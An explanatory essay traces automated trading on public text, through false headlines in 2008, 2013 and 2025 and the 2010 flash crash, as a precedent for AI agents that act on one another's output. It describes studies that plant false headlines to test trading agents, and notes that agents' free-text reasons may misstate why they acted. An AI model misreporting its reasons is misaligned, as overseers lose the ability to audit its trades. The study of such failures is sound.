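# Automated trading on public text as a precedent for AI agents that act on one another's output

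## How programs came to read public text and act on it

In automated trading on public text, a computer program reads news stories, company filings or social media posts and buys or sells securities in response, with no person approving each trade. Banks, hedge funds and specialist trading firms adopted the practice in the 2000s, as news agencies began to sell their stories in a form software could parse. Some of these programs have since traded on text that was false, stale or planted. The best-known example is a false report of explosions at the White House that hackers posted from the Associated Press's Twitter account in April 2013.

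More recently, AI agents have also begun to read public text and act on it, in markets and well outside them. An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model (software that has learned from very large amounts of text to read and write prose) and can take actions, such as placing an order or changing a file. Some of the public text that agents read now comes from other agents. Nobody has decades of records on how this goes wrong, and the closest substitute comes from markets, where exchanges log orders to a fraction of a second and regulators have investigated the worst days in detail. How far the comparison holds depends on the mechanics, so it helps to trace how a single headline affects a price.

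### From headline to order

Halden is an imaginary drug company whose shares trade at $40. At ten in the morning, it announces on a newswire and its website that a regulator has refused its new medicine. The announcement is immediately public, but hardly anyone will have read it within the first second.

News agencies and data vendors send stories to paying subscribers as structured data that a program can read. The headline and body come with separate fields for the time of release, the subject and the company's ticker (the short symbol under which its shares trade). With these fields, a program doesn't have to work out whether "Halden" is a company or a surname, as it must when it reads social media or the open web.

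Software then scores the story, usually for relevance, novelty and tone. Relevance is how much the story concerns the company, rather than just mentioning it. Novelty is how much it differs from recent stories, so that four rewrites of one announcement do not count as four pieces of news. Tone, which traders call sentiment, is how good or bad the story is for the company. Halden's refusal might score 0.98 for relevance and 1 for novelty on scales that end at 1, and −0.8 for tone on a scale from −1 to +1. None of these scores measures whether the story is true, so a fabricated report of the refusal would score just as well, because it would also be about the company, new and strongly negative. An old story can also score as new if it reappears without its date and the software compares it only with stories from the past few weeks.

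A rule or a statistical model turns the scores into a decision. A simple rule might sell 5,000 shares for no less than $39.80 each if relevance exceeds 0.9, novelty exceeds 0.8 and tone is below −0.5. A statistical model would set the thresholds and the order size based on how prices moved after thousands of past stories. Either way, the story is a trigger, meaning an item of text or data whose arrival makes an automated system act.

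The order goes to an exchange, which keeps an order book for each share, a list of the standing offers to buy and to sell, ranked by price. Suppose the book for Halden holds offers to buy 1,000 shares at $40.00, 2,000 at $39.90 and 3,000 at $39.80. The program sells 1,000 shares at $40.00, 2,000 at $39.90 and 2,000 at $39.80. It gets an average of $39.88 a share, and the highest remaining offer to buy is now $39.80. If buyers had wanted ten times as many shares at each price, the whole order would have sold at $40.00. That second book would have had more liquidity, meaning that traders could buy or sell more shares without moving the price much.

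Much of that liquidity comes from market makers, firms that post offers to buy and to sell all day and earn the difference between the two prices. They can withdraw their offers at any time if they fear that the other side knows something they do not. Many are high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second and hold positions briefly. Other high-frequency traders make money by trading at a market maker's old price before the market maker can change it. A seller does not need to own any Halden shares. In a short sale, a trader borrows shares, sells them and buys them back later, keeping the difference if the price has dropped. Someone who plants bad news can profit in the same way.

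The exchange publishes the trade at $39.80 almost at once, and programs that never received the headline read the new price. A trend-following program sells because the price is falling. The drop also triggers a stop-loss, a standing instruction to sell once the price falls to a set level. Programs that read only the price have no access to the headline's provenance (the record of where it came from, who wrote it and when).

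### From word lists to language models

The older programs read text only in a limited sense. The simplest looked for a word such as "bankruptcy" near a company's name, or counted the words in a story that appeared on lists of positive and negative words. Later versions used classifiers trained on labelled stories. Each program produced a number, and a rule that a person had written, or at least tested, determined how the program would act on it.

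Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, set out the newer arrangement as a function:

π(m, x) = (a, q, tp, sl)

Here π is the agent, m is a snapshot of the market (prices, volume, technical indicators) and x is whatever text the agent has from news, social media, company data and commentary. The agent outputs an action a (buy, sell or hold), a number of shares q, and two price levels at which to close the position, tp to take a profit and sl to stop a loss. The agent built for the paper's tests is only 130 lines of Python around one call to a language model. It goes from x to a without a separate score in between. Its approach to text is, in the paper's words, to "treat news as evidence and act on it."

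Unlike a word list, an agent of this kind can take into account that a refusal in one country doesn't affect Halden's sales in another, or that a rival will benefit. It may also notice that a report names no source. But the wording of a report can now directly influence the order, and researchers have begun to plant headlines in experiments to measure how much effect a well-phrased falsehood can have.

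In *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare what an auditor can check in conventional trading algorithms and in language-model agents. Oversight of conventional algorithms assumes that the logic is written down, that the system's state is the firm's own book of positions, which staff reconcile daily, and that a tested version will do the same thing again on the same inputs. Language-model agents instead give reasons in free text that may misstate why they acted, keep memories of their own, and do not reliably repeat a decision. Ren and colleagues illustrate the effect of memory with a hypothetical trade in the chipmaker Nvidia. On day 1, an agent reads an altered headline about an upgrade and notes in its memory that the company has good prospects. On day 3, relying on that note, it buys 2,000 shares, and on day 5 it buys another 1,000. A review begins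 only on day 9, after the trade has lost money. An investigator could match a keyword program's order to its trigger by timestamp, because the two would normally fall within the same second, but in this example the second purchase comes four days after the headline.

Language-model agents are also slow. Wang and Saxena write that these agents reason in milliseconds, but they also note that earlier designs, which make many model calls in a row, take minutes to reach each decision, and by then the advantage from the news has decayed. Minutes seems the more realistic figure for any elaborate design. An agent will therefore often read a headline after faster programs have already pushed the price down in response to it, and it may well take the fall as a sign that the headline is true. That would be a mistake, because corroboration requires a second source that did not copy the first, and the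 headline itself caused the fall.

### Retail trading agents in 2026

Trading programs used to belong mainly to professionals. In 2026 several brokerages that serve ordinary investors opened their platforms to agents, on quite different terms.

The American brokerage Public began rolling out agents on 31 March 2026 and called itself the first brokerage to do so (Public, 2026). Its agents are near the old-fashioned end of the range. The customer describes a task in plain language, and the agent carries it out once the stated conditions are met. The company says an agent "only ever does what you tell it to do" (FX News Group, *Public introduces AI Agents for portfolios*).

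Robinhood (2026) went further on 27 May by letting customers connect agents they choose to a separate account through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting language models to outside data and tools. The agents may place orders without the customer's input on each one. One of the company's examples is an agent that trades on public text by monitoring a sector for analyst upgrades and shifting money toward the strongest opportunities. In its disclosures, the company warns that agents may act on outdated information and says it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" them.

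On 29 September Robinhood (2026) announced agents inside its own app, for customers who do not want to connect anything. By default, customers must approve each trade manually, but they can switch this requirement off. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the user chose among three models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic.

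Interactive Brokers (2026) announced an integration on 1 June that lets Anthropic's model Claude study a client's account and draft instructions to trade, which wait in a separate tab until the client approves them. The firm has since added ChatGPT, Grok and any other tool that supports the protocol, and it still promises, in *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools*, that instructions "never become orders automatically." Neither the announcement nor that page gives the number of users. eToro, Public and Coinbase also let customers connect their own agents, according to Roberts.

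Robinhood has published the most figures. Its customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July, The Information reported, and more than 150,000 by late September, according to Robinhood. The September count equals about 0.5% of its roughly 29 million customers. Chief executive Vlad Tenev said on the 27 October results call that agent accounts held more than $250 million, according to the Chinese-language transcript in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That is about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion on the platform. It averages about $1,700 per account on September's count, or less if customers have opened more accounts since.

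Robinhood's figure of nearly 30 million a day counts uses of its tools, which also supply market data and details of the customer's portfolio. Roberts wrote that agents were "transacting" on the platform that many times a day, but 30 million uses across 150,000 accounts is about 200 per account, which looks much more like software checking prices than trading. Retail agents probably cannot yet move the share price of a large company, but they might be able to move that of a thinly traded one, with few standing offers in its order book.

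### Agent chains and how they fail

Among the add-ons that Robinhood listed for its agents is a service, at $8 a month, that tracks emerging narratives in social media chatter across thousands of American stocks. A customer who subscribes has put together a sequence: people and bots post, software condenses the posts, an agent buys, and the exchange publishes a price that other programs read. This is close to a complete agent chain, which is a sequence of automated systems in which one system's public output becomes the next one's reason to act. (The condensed posts go to subscribers only, so that link is not fully public.)

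A relay error occurs when such a chain passes on a mistake because each system treats the last one's output as sound. Suppose a flood-warning agent misreads a river gauge, taking feet for metres, and publishes an alert. A haulage company's agent reads the alert and posts a notice that the local depot will close. A supermarket's purchasing agent reads the notice and cancels three days of deliveries. The haulage and supermarket agents both responded sensibly to what they read, and the supermarket's agent saw neither the gauge nor the alert.

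A common-input failure occurs when many systems act wrongly at once because they read the same bad item, so it doesn't need a chain of that length. Suppose someone forges a security notice about a piece of free software that thousands of online shops use to take payments. Four hundred of the shops run agents that watch for such notices. Within the hour, all four hundred agents have removed the software without reading anything another shop's agent wrote, and their shops can no longer take payments.

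The two failures need different remedies. If the supermarket's agent had traced the depot notice back to the gauge, the deliveries would have gone ahead. The shops' agents were already reading the original notice, so tracing it back would not have helped them, and neither would asking a second agent that had read the same notice. In markets the two failures tend to occur together, as some programs sell in response to a headline and others sell in response to the resulting price.

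Shared models make the common-input failure more likely. Roberts wonders what would happen if trading agents conferred and moved in or out of an asset en masse. Agents that run on a handful of models and read the same feeds can arrive at the same trade without conferring. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, cite a measurement from a prediction market (a market in bets on future events) in which ten language-model forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. They also argue that markets are an extreme case of a general problem, because trades are hard to undo and one agent's output immediately becomes another's input. They find the same safeguards missing in agents for medicine, law and software.

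That is a reason to expect the market record to apply to AI agents, but there are also reasons to doubt it. When a trader's program sells by mistake, other traders can profit by buying, which pulls the price back, but no one makes money by reversing a supermarket's cancelled deliveries. An exchange can also halt all its trading at once, and the open web has no equivalent.

The largest difference between automated trading and AI agents that act on one another's output is who writes the text. For most of the past two decades, people wrote the headlines, and trading programs passed prices and orders to one another. An agent that publishes a paragraph passes on a claim with reasons and possibly instructions, and the agent that reads it may be unable to tell whether a person ever checked any of it. This leaves open which lessons from markets still hold when an agent writes the text.

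## Three false headlines traced from source to price

In September 2008, April 2013 and April 2025, a false headline moved American share prices within minutes. Companies, journalists and economists later published enough timestamps to trace most of each headline's path from its source to the price. Both people and programs passed the headlines along. Which of them acted at each step matters, because a chain that failed when a reporter didn't read an article properly is weak evidence about chains without reporters.

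### United Airlines, 8 September 2008

On 10 December 2002 the *Chicago Tribune* accurately reported that United's parent company had filed for bankruptcy. That article, the source of the false headline in this case, stayed in the online database of the Tribune Company's newspapers, which included the *Sun-Sentinel* in Florida.

According to Tribune Company's *Tribune Says Confusion Over 2002 Article Started with Google Search Agent* (2008), the article had a single visit at 1:00:34 a.m. Eastern time on Sunday 7 September 2008. Hardly anyone was reading the *Sun-Sentinel*'s business pages at that hour, and the company believed that this one visit was enough to put a link to the article in a box headed "Popular Stories Business: Most Viewed". The program that filled the box evidently required neither a minimum number of visits nor a recent article.

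Google's crawler, the program that fetches web pages for its index, found the link soon afterwards. Cohen (2008) published the crawler's log on behalf of Google News in *Update on United Airlines story*. The link was not in the box at 1:17:35 but had appeared by 1:36:38, and the crawler fetched the article 19 seconds later. The text lacked a newspaper's usual dateline, but the *Sun-Sentinel*'s page showed the current date, 7 September 2008, above it. Because the link was new and the page showed the current date, Google's software indexed the story as new.

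Tribune and Google disagreed about whether Google should have recognised the article as old. Tribune said Google's crawler had fetched the same article, at the same web address, on 2 and 3 September and had apparently treated it as old. Cohen wrote that Google News first crawled the story after following the link from the box. Both statements could be true if Google kept separate records for its general index and for Google News, but neither company said it did. If Tribune was right, checking the earlier crawls would have stopped the story at Google News. Tribune also said it had asked Google months before to stop crawling its newspapers for Google News.

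Tribune at first suggested that Google had sent readers to the article and so pushed it onto the most-viewed list, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tribune, Google trade blame in United Airlines stock fiasco* (2008). But Tribune's own later chronology shows that the link was already up when the first reader arrived from Google News at 1:39:59, which resolves that part of the dispute. Traffic then grew through Sunday, mostly from Google, so the "most viewed" label may well have become accurate by the evening.

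The next link was a reporter at Income Securities Advisors, a Florida newsletter on the bonds of troubled companies. The newsletter supplied items to Bloomberg's terminals, the screens on which finance professionals read news and prices. Its publisher, Richard Lehmann, told the Los Angeles Times that the reporter routinely searched the web for "bankruptcy 2008". On Monday morning the search turned up the United story with a weekend date. The page also looked current because it included an item on Hurricane Ike. The reporter thought the story was new and posted a summary.

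Reading the whole article would probably have prevented this. It mentioned a United share price of 97 cents, but the shares cost about $12 by then. In a statement quoted by Out-Law News (2008), Tribune pointed out that the reader comments below the article were dated 2002, and added that nobody who passed the story along seemed to have read it. The newsletter's reporter had a date, a search result and a familiar newspaper's website, which all seemed to support the story, but the date came from the page template, and the article appeared in the search results because of that date.

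*The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, is the main source for what happened next. The newsletter's summary reached Bloomberg's service at about 10:53 a.m., when United was trading at $11.85, down from $12.30 at Friday's close. The price began to drop steeply at about 10:57 and hit $3.00 at 11:00, 76% below Friday's close. A headline citing the article did not appear on Bloomberg News terminals until about 11:03. Nasdaq, which listed the shares, halted trading in them at about 11:07.

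The share price reached its low about three minutes before the Bloomberg headline appeared, so the usual account, in which the headline set off the panic, has the order wrong. Three minutes is a narrow margin, though, because Carvalho and colleagues took the sequence of news items from press reports, which give approximate times. Some traders may have sold on the summary posted at 10:53, and others on the falling price alone. The record does not show who sold or how many of the orders came from programs. Carvalho and colleagues also cite Lei and Li (2010), who found that trades became much more frequent during the plunge and spread across more exchanges, but did not get larger. That pattern is compatible with software splitting up orders but does not prove it.

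By the time of the halt, the price had climbed back to about $8. Some buyers had evidently decided, before any correction, that $3 was too low, or had opened the article and seen that it was old. Bloomberg first reported United's denial at 11:16, nine minutes after the halt. Trading resumed at 12:30 near $11.25. Nasdaq let the earlier trades stand, so investors who had sold at the bottom did not recover their losses.

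United closed at $10.92, down 11.2% on the day, although by then the truth had been public for hours. To find out how much of that loss came from the false story, Carvalho and colleagues had to estimate where the price would have been without it. They assumed that United's return in any period depended on three other returns:

r_UA − r = c + β_M(r_M − r) + β_A(r_A − r) + β_O(r_O − r) + e

Here r_UA is the return on United's shares and r is the risk-free interest rate. The three factors are the returns on the American stock market (r_M, from the S&P 500 index), airlines worldwide (r_A) and crude oil (r_O). Each β measures how strongly United's return responds to one factor, c is a constant, and e is the part of the return the factors don't explain. The economists estimated the equation on 15-minute returns from 3 March to 5 September 2008, the last trading day before the episode. The estimates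 were about 1.9 for the market, 1.4 for airlines and −1.3 for oil. So if the market rose 1% in 15 minutes and airlines and oil did not move, United would typically rise about 1.9%.

They then fed in the actual returns on the three factors from 8 September onwards, with e set to zero, and added up the predicted returns, starting from Friday's closing price. The resulting counterfactual estimates the path the price would have taken if the old article had stayed in the archive.

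United's actual price stayed more than two standard errors below that path until the close on Wednesday 10 September. It returned to within one standard error on the sixth trading session, Monday 15 September, and reached the path on the seventh. Excluding the day of the event, the gap averaged 19% in the first week and peaked at 25%. Between 16 and 24 September it averaged 0.3%.

The three factors explain only about 40% of the variation in United's returns, so the uncertainty around the path grows quickly. The study's residual error is 0.013 per quarter-hour, which by my calculation puts two standard errors at about 20% of the price after three sessions.

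The early breaches of the band are therefore narrow. The paper's argument rests on the size of the gap and on how well the model fits after the gap closes, which seems sounder.

Carvalho and colleagues then tested why the recovery took a week, even though investors could easily have learned on the first day that the story was six years old.

- **Liquidity.** If the shock had scared traders away from United, the shares might have settled at a lower price for want of buyers. The gap between the best offers to buy and to sell would then have stayed wide and trading would have stayed thin. The gap was six cents at the close on 8 September but no more than three cents on the following days, close to its average for the year. Trading volume ran somewhat above the level that a separate model predicted.
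- **Distrust of news about United.** In a theory by Epstein and Schneider, investors who can't judge the quality of news assume the worst, and so react more to bad news than to good. The theory implies that United's price should have swung more than usual after the event, with unusually large falls. Volatility was normal or low on the days after 8 September, and the balance of large falls and rises was, if anything, better than predicted.
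- **The banking crisis.** The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September, and United depended on a deal with JP Morgan Chase, which was also Lehman's main clearing bank. Adding the returns on financial shares to the model improved its fit to the earlier data but barely changed the counterfactual path.

None of the three explained the delay. Carvalho, Klagge and Moench left the question unanswered in a later summary, *How Well Do Financial Markets Separate News from Noise?* (2011). They judged a week a long time for a share price to absorb a piece of news, but probably too short to affect what companies invest.

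The false story also lowered the share prices of airlines it did not concern. American, Continental, Delta and US Airways fell between 25.6% and 31.8% at their worst that morning, at the same time as United, and closed between 2.5% and 5.3% down. Their prices also took about a week to return to the paths that the same kind of model predicted. A rival's bankruptcy can help an airline by removing a competitor, but it can also be a sign that the whole industry is in trouble, and traders (or their programs) evidently gave that more weight. At the low point, the five companies together had lost about $3.5 billion in market value, including $1.2 billion for United.

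The slow recovery may be the most useful finding for agent chains. A correction reached everyone who had read the story, on the same screens and within half an hour, but the effects lasted for days, including at four companies the correction did not mention.

### The hacked Associated Press tweet, 23 April 2013

The second case had far fewer links. At 13:07:50 Eastern time, the Associated Press (AP) Twitter account posted a false report that there had been explosions at the White House and that President Barack Obama was injured. A group called the Syrian Electronic Army later claimed responsibility for hacking the account.

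The fall lasted a little over two minutes. The Week put it at 0.9% of the S&P 500, or $136 billion, and The Fiscal Times' *How One Phony Tweet Caused Market-Wide Chaos* (2013) at about $140 billion. *Fast Traders Make a Quick Buck* (Baldauf and Mollner, 2016) gives the most precise timing. It follows a Toronto Stock Exchange fund that tracks the S&P 500, whose price dropped from 18.085 to 17.915 Canadian dollars. At 13:10:02 an AP writer, Sam Hananel, tweeted that hackers had taken over the account. Four seconds later Evan McMorris-Santoro, a White House correspondent, tweeted from the White House basement that the account seemed to have been hacked. Prices recovered about as quickly as they had fallen, and the S&P 500 ended the day up 1.04%.

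The kind of provenance check that most software could run would not have caught this tweet, because it came from the AP's real account, although an impostor wrote it. Corroboration would have worked, since reporters were inside the White House and would have noticed two explosions. But the first of the two denials took 132 seconds to arrive, and a trader who waited that long would have missed most of the profit if the report had been true.

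The next day, Businessweek (2013) reported a "consensus" that a handful of trading algorithms had read the tweet and sold first, across a broad range of stocks, bonds and commodities. As prices dropped, high-frequency firms withdrew and liquidity dried up. Commentators quoted in The Week likewise blamed programs that scan news and Twitter for particular words.

Fortune named some of the suppliers. Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters sold news scored for trading algorithms, and Streambase had let clients feed tweets into their trading programs since 2009. But the article also reported the main evidence against the consensus. Eric Hunsader, who ran the market data firm Nanex, said that high-frequency firms did not react until 15 seconds after the tweet. Most algorithms respond within milliseconds, and most of those that read news were set up for scheduled items such as the monthly jobs figures. Hunsader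 concluded that people had probably made the first trades and that programs that follow prices had then joined in. By his count, 20% of the market's trading volume disappeared within 20 seconds.

Fifteen seconds is about how long a person would take to read a tweet, believe it and sell, but it is very slow for a program that reads Twitter directly. The delay is therefore evidence against the simplest explanation, in which a keyword scanner detected "explosions" and sold at once. A program could still have sold after waiting for some number of retweets or receiving an alert from another company's software.

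In *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*, Karppi and Crawford argue that outsiders cannot determine which of two routes led from the tweet to the selling. The Wire's *Collidoscope* summarises both. On the first, companies such as Dataminr, whose software mines social media for market-moving news, alerted human traders, who sold. On the second, trading algorithms read Twitter and sold with no person involved. Both routes produce the same orders at nearly the same time, so telling them apart would require seeing inside programs that their owners keep secret. Karppi told Research & Development World that it is "almost impossible" to know exactly what a particular financial algorithm does. He also rejected the common description of the event as a system failure, since the algorithms had worked as designed. That seems right, but designing an algorithm to sell on one unconfirmed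 tweet is itself open to criticism.

The exchange's records do not fill the gap. Baldauf and Mollner had a full record of the day's trades in Toronto, which named the member firms on each side unless they had chosen to stay anonymous. They used the morning's trading to identify which firms tended to have fast clients. In roughly the 20 seconds after the tweet, the faster firms were better at cancelling offers at out-of-date prices, which left slower firms to make the losing trades. Over about the next two minutes, the faster firms posted new offers first and traded more at the updated prices.

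So fast traders, most likely programs, protected themselves early. But a program can do that by watching the prices of related securities, without reading any text. The Toronto timestamps are accurate only to the second, and Baldauf and Mollner could not be sure how closely they matched Twitter's clock, so they started their window ten seconds before the tweet. A single member firm may also trade for pension funds, private investors and high-frequency traders. Even a complete record of trades therefore doesn't show whether the first seller was a person.

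### The tariff-pause headline, 7 April 2025

On 2 April 2025, President Donald Trump announced tariffs on goods from most of the world, and share prices fell for days. At about 8:30 a.m. on Monday 7 April, a Fox News host asked Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, whether the administration would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett replied that the president would decide what the president would decide. Less than two hours later, the exchange had become a headline in capital letters that Trump was considering a 90-day pause for every country except China.

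*Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause* (Czopek, 2025) has the fullest timeline. The table below also draws on CNN's *How Actual ‘Fake News’ on X Caused Real Market Whiplash Monday Morning* (2025) and Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. For the rise before 10:00, it uses The New World's *Was Trump’s market carnage the plan all along?* Where the sources differ by a minute or two, the table gives the range.

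| Time (a.m., Eastern) | Event | Who acted | Missing check |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 9:45 | Share prices begin to recover | Unknown | |
| 10:09 | The rise speeds up | Unknown | |
| 10:11 | Hammer Capital, an anonymous account on X with around 700 followers, posts the headline | Probably a person | No source for the claim |
| 10:12 | T3 Live, another X account, posts it; traders cheer on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange | People, as far as anyone knows | No source for the claim |
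| 10:13 | "Walter Bloomberg", an anonymous X account with some 850,000 followers, posts it | A person | Nothing on the main newswires |
| 10:14–10:15 | Anchors on the business channel CNBC read it out | People | Source still unknown, as one anchor said on air |
| 10:16–10:18 | CNBC shows it in an on-screen banner | A person | An employee wrongly believed that colleagues had confirmed it |
| 10:19–10:20 | Reuters sends an alert, citing CNBC | People | CNBC had no source of its own |
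| 10:33 | CNBC reports a denial from the White House press secretary | People | |
| 10:38 | A White House account on X also denies the report | People | |

According to Dow Jones Market Data, the S&P 500 gained $2.4 trillion in value between 10:08 and 10:18, then lost $2.5 trillion by 10:41. The index had been down 4.7%, was up 3.4% at one point, and closed down 0.2%.

A person made the decision at nearly every step where the table names an actor, so this case is a poor example of programs misleading one another. Journalists at the time were nevertheless quick to suggest that programs were involved. NBC News wrote that investors "instantly digested" the headline, many of them through software that parses information for signals to buy or sell. That is plausible for the buying, but none of the timelines gives evidence of who placed the orders.

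The case does show well how a claim loses its qualifications as others repeat it. Hassett had declined to answer, but the headline reported that Trump was considering a pause. The CNBC anchor David Faber said on air that the channel was still trying to source the report, but the banner carried the claim without that warning. At 10:14 the website ForexLive told readers to be very careful with the headline and noted that some people were already citing CNBC, which had only said that others were reporting it (investingLive's *A report says Hassett says Trump mulling 90-day pause on tariffs* (2025) preserves the post). The index kept rising for about four more minutes.

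Two Reuters journalists told The Desk (2025) that the agency's alert drew on the Walter Bloomberg post, but that Reuters waited until CNBC aired a similar report before sending the alert to clients. CNBC's anchors were repeating the headline circulating on X, so CNBC's report was not independent corroboration. In its withdrawal notice, Reuters (2025) named only the CNBC headline as its source. Anyone who read both the Reuters alert and the CNBC banner would have counted two reputable news organisations and had no way to see that both reports traced back to anonymous accounts.

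Nobody has established where the headline began. The person behind Hammer Capital told NBC News that the post was a reaction to CNBC and Reuters, but pointed to a Reuters headline published nine minutes after the post. They later wrote that "trading desks started sending out this headline at 10:09". A screenshot of an apparent Goldman Sachs note with the headline also circulated, but the bank said it searched its email and found no evidence that the note was authentic. The person behind Hammer Capital said publicly that they had traded on the price swing, which suggests a possible motive but isn't evidence that they invented the claim.

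On Wednesday 9 April, Trump announced a 90-day pause on some tariffs for every country except China, a policy close to the headline that the White House had called fake news on Monday. House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2026) have since asked for an investigation into possible insider trading and market manipulation over the whole period from 6 to 9 April, rather than around this headline specifically. Someone may have known of a plan on Monday morning, but nothing in the published timelines supports that.

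### Reading a price move as confirmation

The owner of the Walter Bloomberg account later told the Wall Street Journal that they had seen the headline on X, found nothing on the main newswires, and traced it to a post by a trading firm. The owner wrote: "Given the market movement (+4.5%), I deemed the headline reliable." The price move persuaded the owner even though the story's absence from the newswires was a good reason to doubt it.

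CNBC did a milder version of the same thing. Its anchors saw shares jump, searched their screens for the cause, and found only the headline. Because the large rise had no other explanation, it made the headline seem more likely to be true. Viewers then heard the story from a respected channel, and some presumably bought shares.

The error is easiest to see with numbers. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a headline is true after a price rise equal the odds beforehand multiplied by a ratio:

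P(rise if the headline is true) ÷ P(rise if the headline is false)

If traders buy as soon as they see a headline, a rise in the market shows that people have read it but is almost no evidence that it is true. Suppose a reader gives an unsourced headline a 10% chance of being true, and a true one would lift the market 95% of the time. If thousands of traders buy on sight, a false one might lift it 90% of the time. The rise is then only about 1.06 times as likely if the headline is true as if it is false, so the headline's chance of being true goes from 10% to 10.5%. The reader would get 84% instead by assuming that the market rises after only 2% of false headlines, which is how often it jumps this much in ordinary ten-minute periods. That assumption raises the ratio from 1.06 to 47.5, but this was not an ordinary period, because thousands of traders had seen the headline.

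The numbers are invented, and the real morning was harder to interpret. Share prices had been recovering since about 9:45 and were rising faster by 10:09, two minutes before the first known post on X. If the owner of the Walter Bloomberg account was right about the 4.5%, and it measured the rise from the morning's low, roughly half of the rise happened before the largest account posted anything. A rise before a headline can be evidence for it, because someone may have traded on knowledge that the public lacked. But a price chart alone would look the same if the rumour was already moving through private messages, or if prices were rebounding after three bad days and someone found a reason for it.

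A price is a tempting check on a headline because it is public, immediate and appears to reflect many independent judgments. For the same reasons, it is the easiest check for an automated trader to run. To discount the market's reaction properly, an agent would need to know when the headline first circulated, and several newsrooms had not established that for the 7 April headline after two days of reporting.

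### Limits of the three reconstructions

Timelines like these show the order of public events but rarely who traded, which was the main question about the AP tweet. The people and companies who supplied the missing details often had something to protect. Google and Tribune each published the part of the record that favoured its own side, and the owner of the Walter Bloomberg account first named Reuters as the source, then gave the fuller account above.

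Only the United study estimates what would have happened without the false text. No such estimate exists for 7 April 2025, and one would be hard to make. The Carvalho method uses the S&P 500 to account for everything else that happened on the day of the false headline, which works because the index barely reacts to news about one airline. It does not work when the headline moves the whole market. The $2.4 trillion is therefore the size of the rise during those ten minutes, and how much of it the headline caused is unknown.

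The choice of cases is a bigger problem. All three are famous because prices moved. A false headline that every program ignored would have left no dip in the chart and probably no article, so we can't tell from these cases how often programs or people act on false text, or whether programs do worse than people. In the United case, a person missed clues that a simple program could have caught, such as a share price of 97 cents. In the AP case, it is disputed whether people or programs made the mistake. Comparing the two would require records that match orders to the accounts and systems behind them, which exchanges and regulators hold but seldom publish.

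## What the SEC and CFTC found about automated crashes

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices fell 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The term "flash crash", meaning a steep price fall that mostly reverses within minutes, comes from that day. It is also one of the few flash crashes for which regulators have used their trading records to publish a detailed account. The findings came from the staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists preliminary findings from 18 May and full findings from 30 September.

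No text set off this crash. Compliance Week reported that the preliminary findings included no evidence of a mistyped order, hacking or terrorism. News about Greece's debts had unsettled markets all day, but Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) wrote in *The Flash Crash* that they knew of no fundamental news that could explain the sudden drop and rebound. The crash matters for agent chains because some programs' trades triggered trades by other programs.

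### A program that sold 9% of the volume

The trouble started in the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index at $50 per point, which made one contract worth about $55,000 that day. All E-Minis trade on one electronic exchange in Chicago, run by CME.

MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints the staff's summary of the findings with light edits. By 2:30 p.m. Eastern time, standing offers to buy E-Minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it already owned. The staff did not name the company. According to Rooney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, press reports widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, a Kansas asset manager, which replied that perhaps 250 other investors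 had traded the contract that day and that it had not meant to disrupt the market.

The company used a program set to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. For an earlier sale of at least this size, the company had combined manual trading with several algorithms that took price and time into account. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours then, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

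A volume target is reasonable on most days. Heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers, so a seller whose sales are a fixed share of the volume will sell more when the market can absorb more. The target fails if the extra volume comes from programs reselling what the seller has just sold.

Suppose other investors trade 910 contracts a minute among themselves and the seller adds 90, for a total of 1,000. The seller's quota for the next minute is 9% of that total, or 90 again, so the pace is steady. Then buyers who want to keep their contracts become scarce. High-frequency traders still buy from the seller but don't want to hold what they buy, so they trade each contract among themselves nine more times within the same minute before it reaches a buyer who keeps it.

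| Minute | Sold by the program | Resales among high-frequency traders | Other investors' trades | Total volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0 | 910 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 90 | 810 | 910 | 1,810 |
| 2 | 163 | 1,467 | 910 | 2,540 |
| 3 | 229 | 2,061 | 910 | 3,200 |
| 4 | 288 | 2,592 | 910 | 3,790 |
| 5 | 341 | 3,069 | 910 | 4,320 |

By minute 5 the program is selling almost four times as fast as at the start, although no new investor has arrived to buy. In general,

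s(t+1) = 0.09 × [B + (1 + k) × s(t)]

where s(t) is the number of contracts the program sells in minute t, B is the other investors' volume and k is the number of resales per contract. Each contract sold therefore adds 0.09 × (1 + k) contracts to the next minute's quota. With nine resales that comes to 0.9, and the pace levels off at 819 contracts a minute. With eleven it comes to 1.08, and the program keeps speeding up until it has nothing left to sell or something stops it.

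The real market had both parts of this loop. The staff found that the program sold faster as volume rose, even though buyers had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier orders. They also found what they called a "hot-potato" effect. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings.

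The example probably overstates the loop, because high-frequency traders trade heavily with each other on any day. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined every regular E-Mini trade from 3 to 6 May. High-frequency accounts made up 34% of volume on the three earlier days and 29% on the day of the crash. The totals show that the seller's program sped up in response to trading by others, but not how much of that trading its own contracts had caused.

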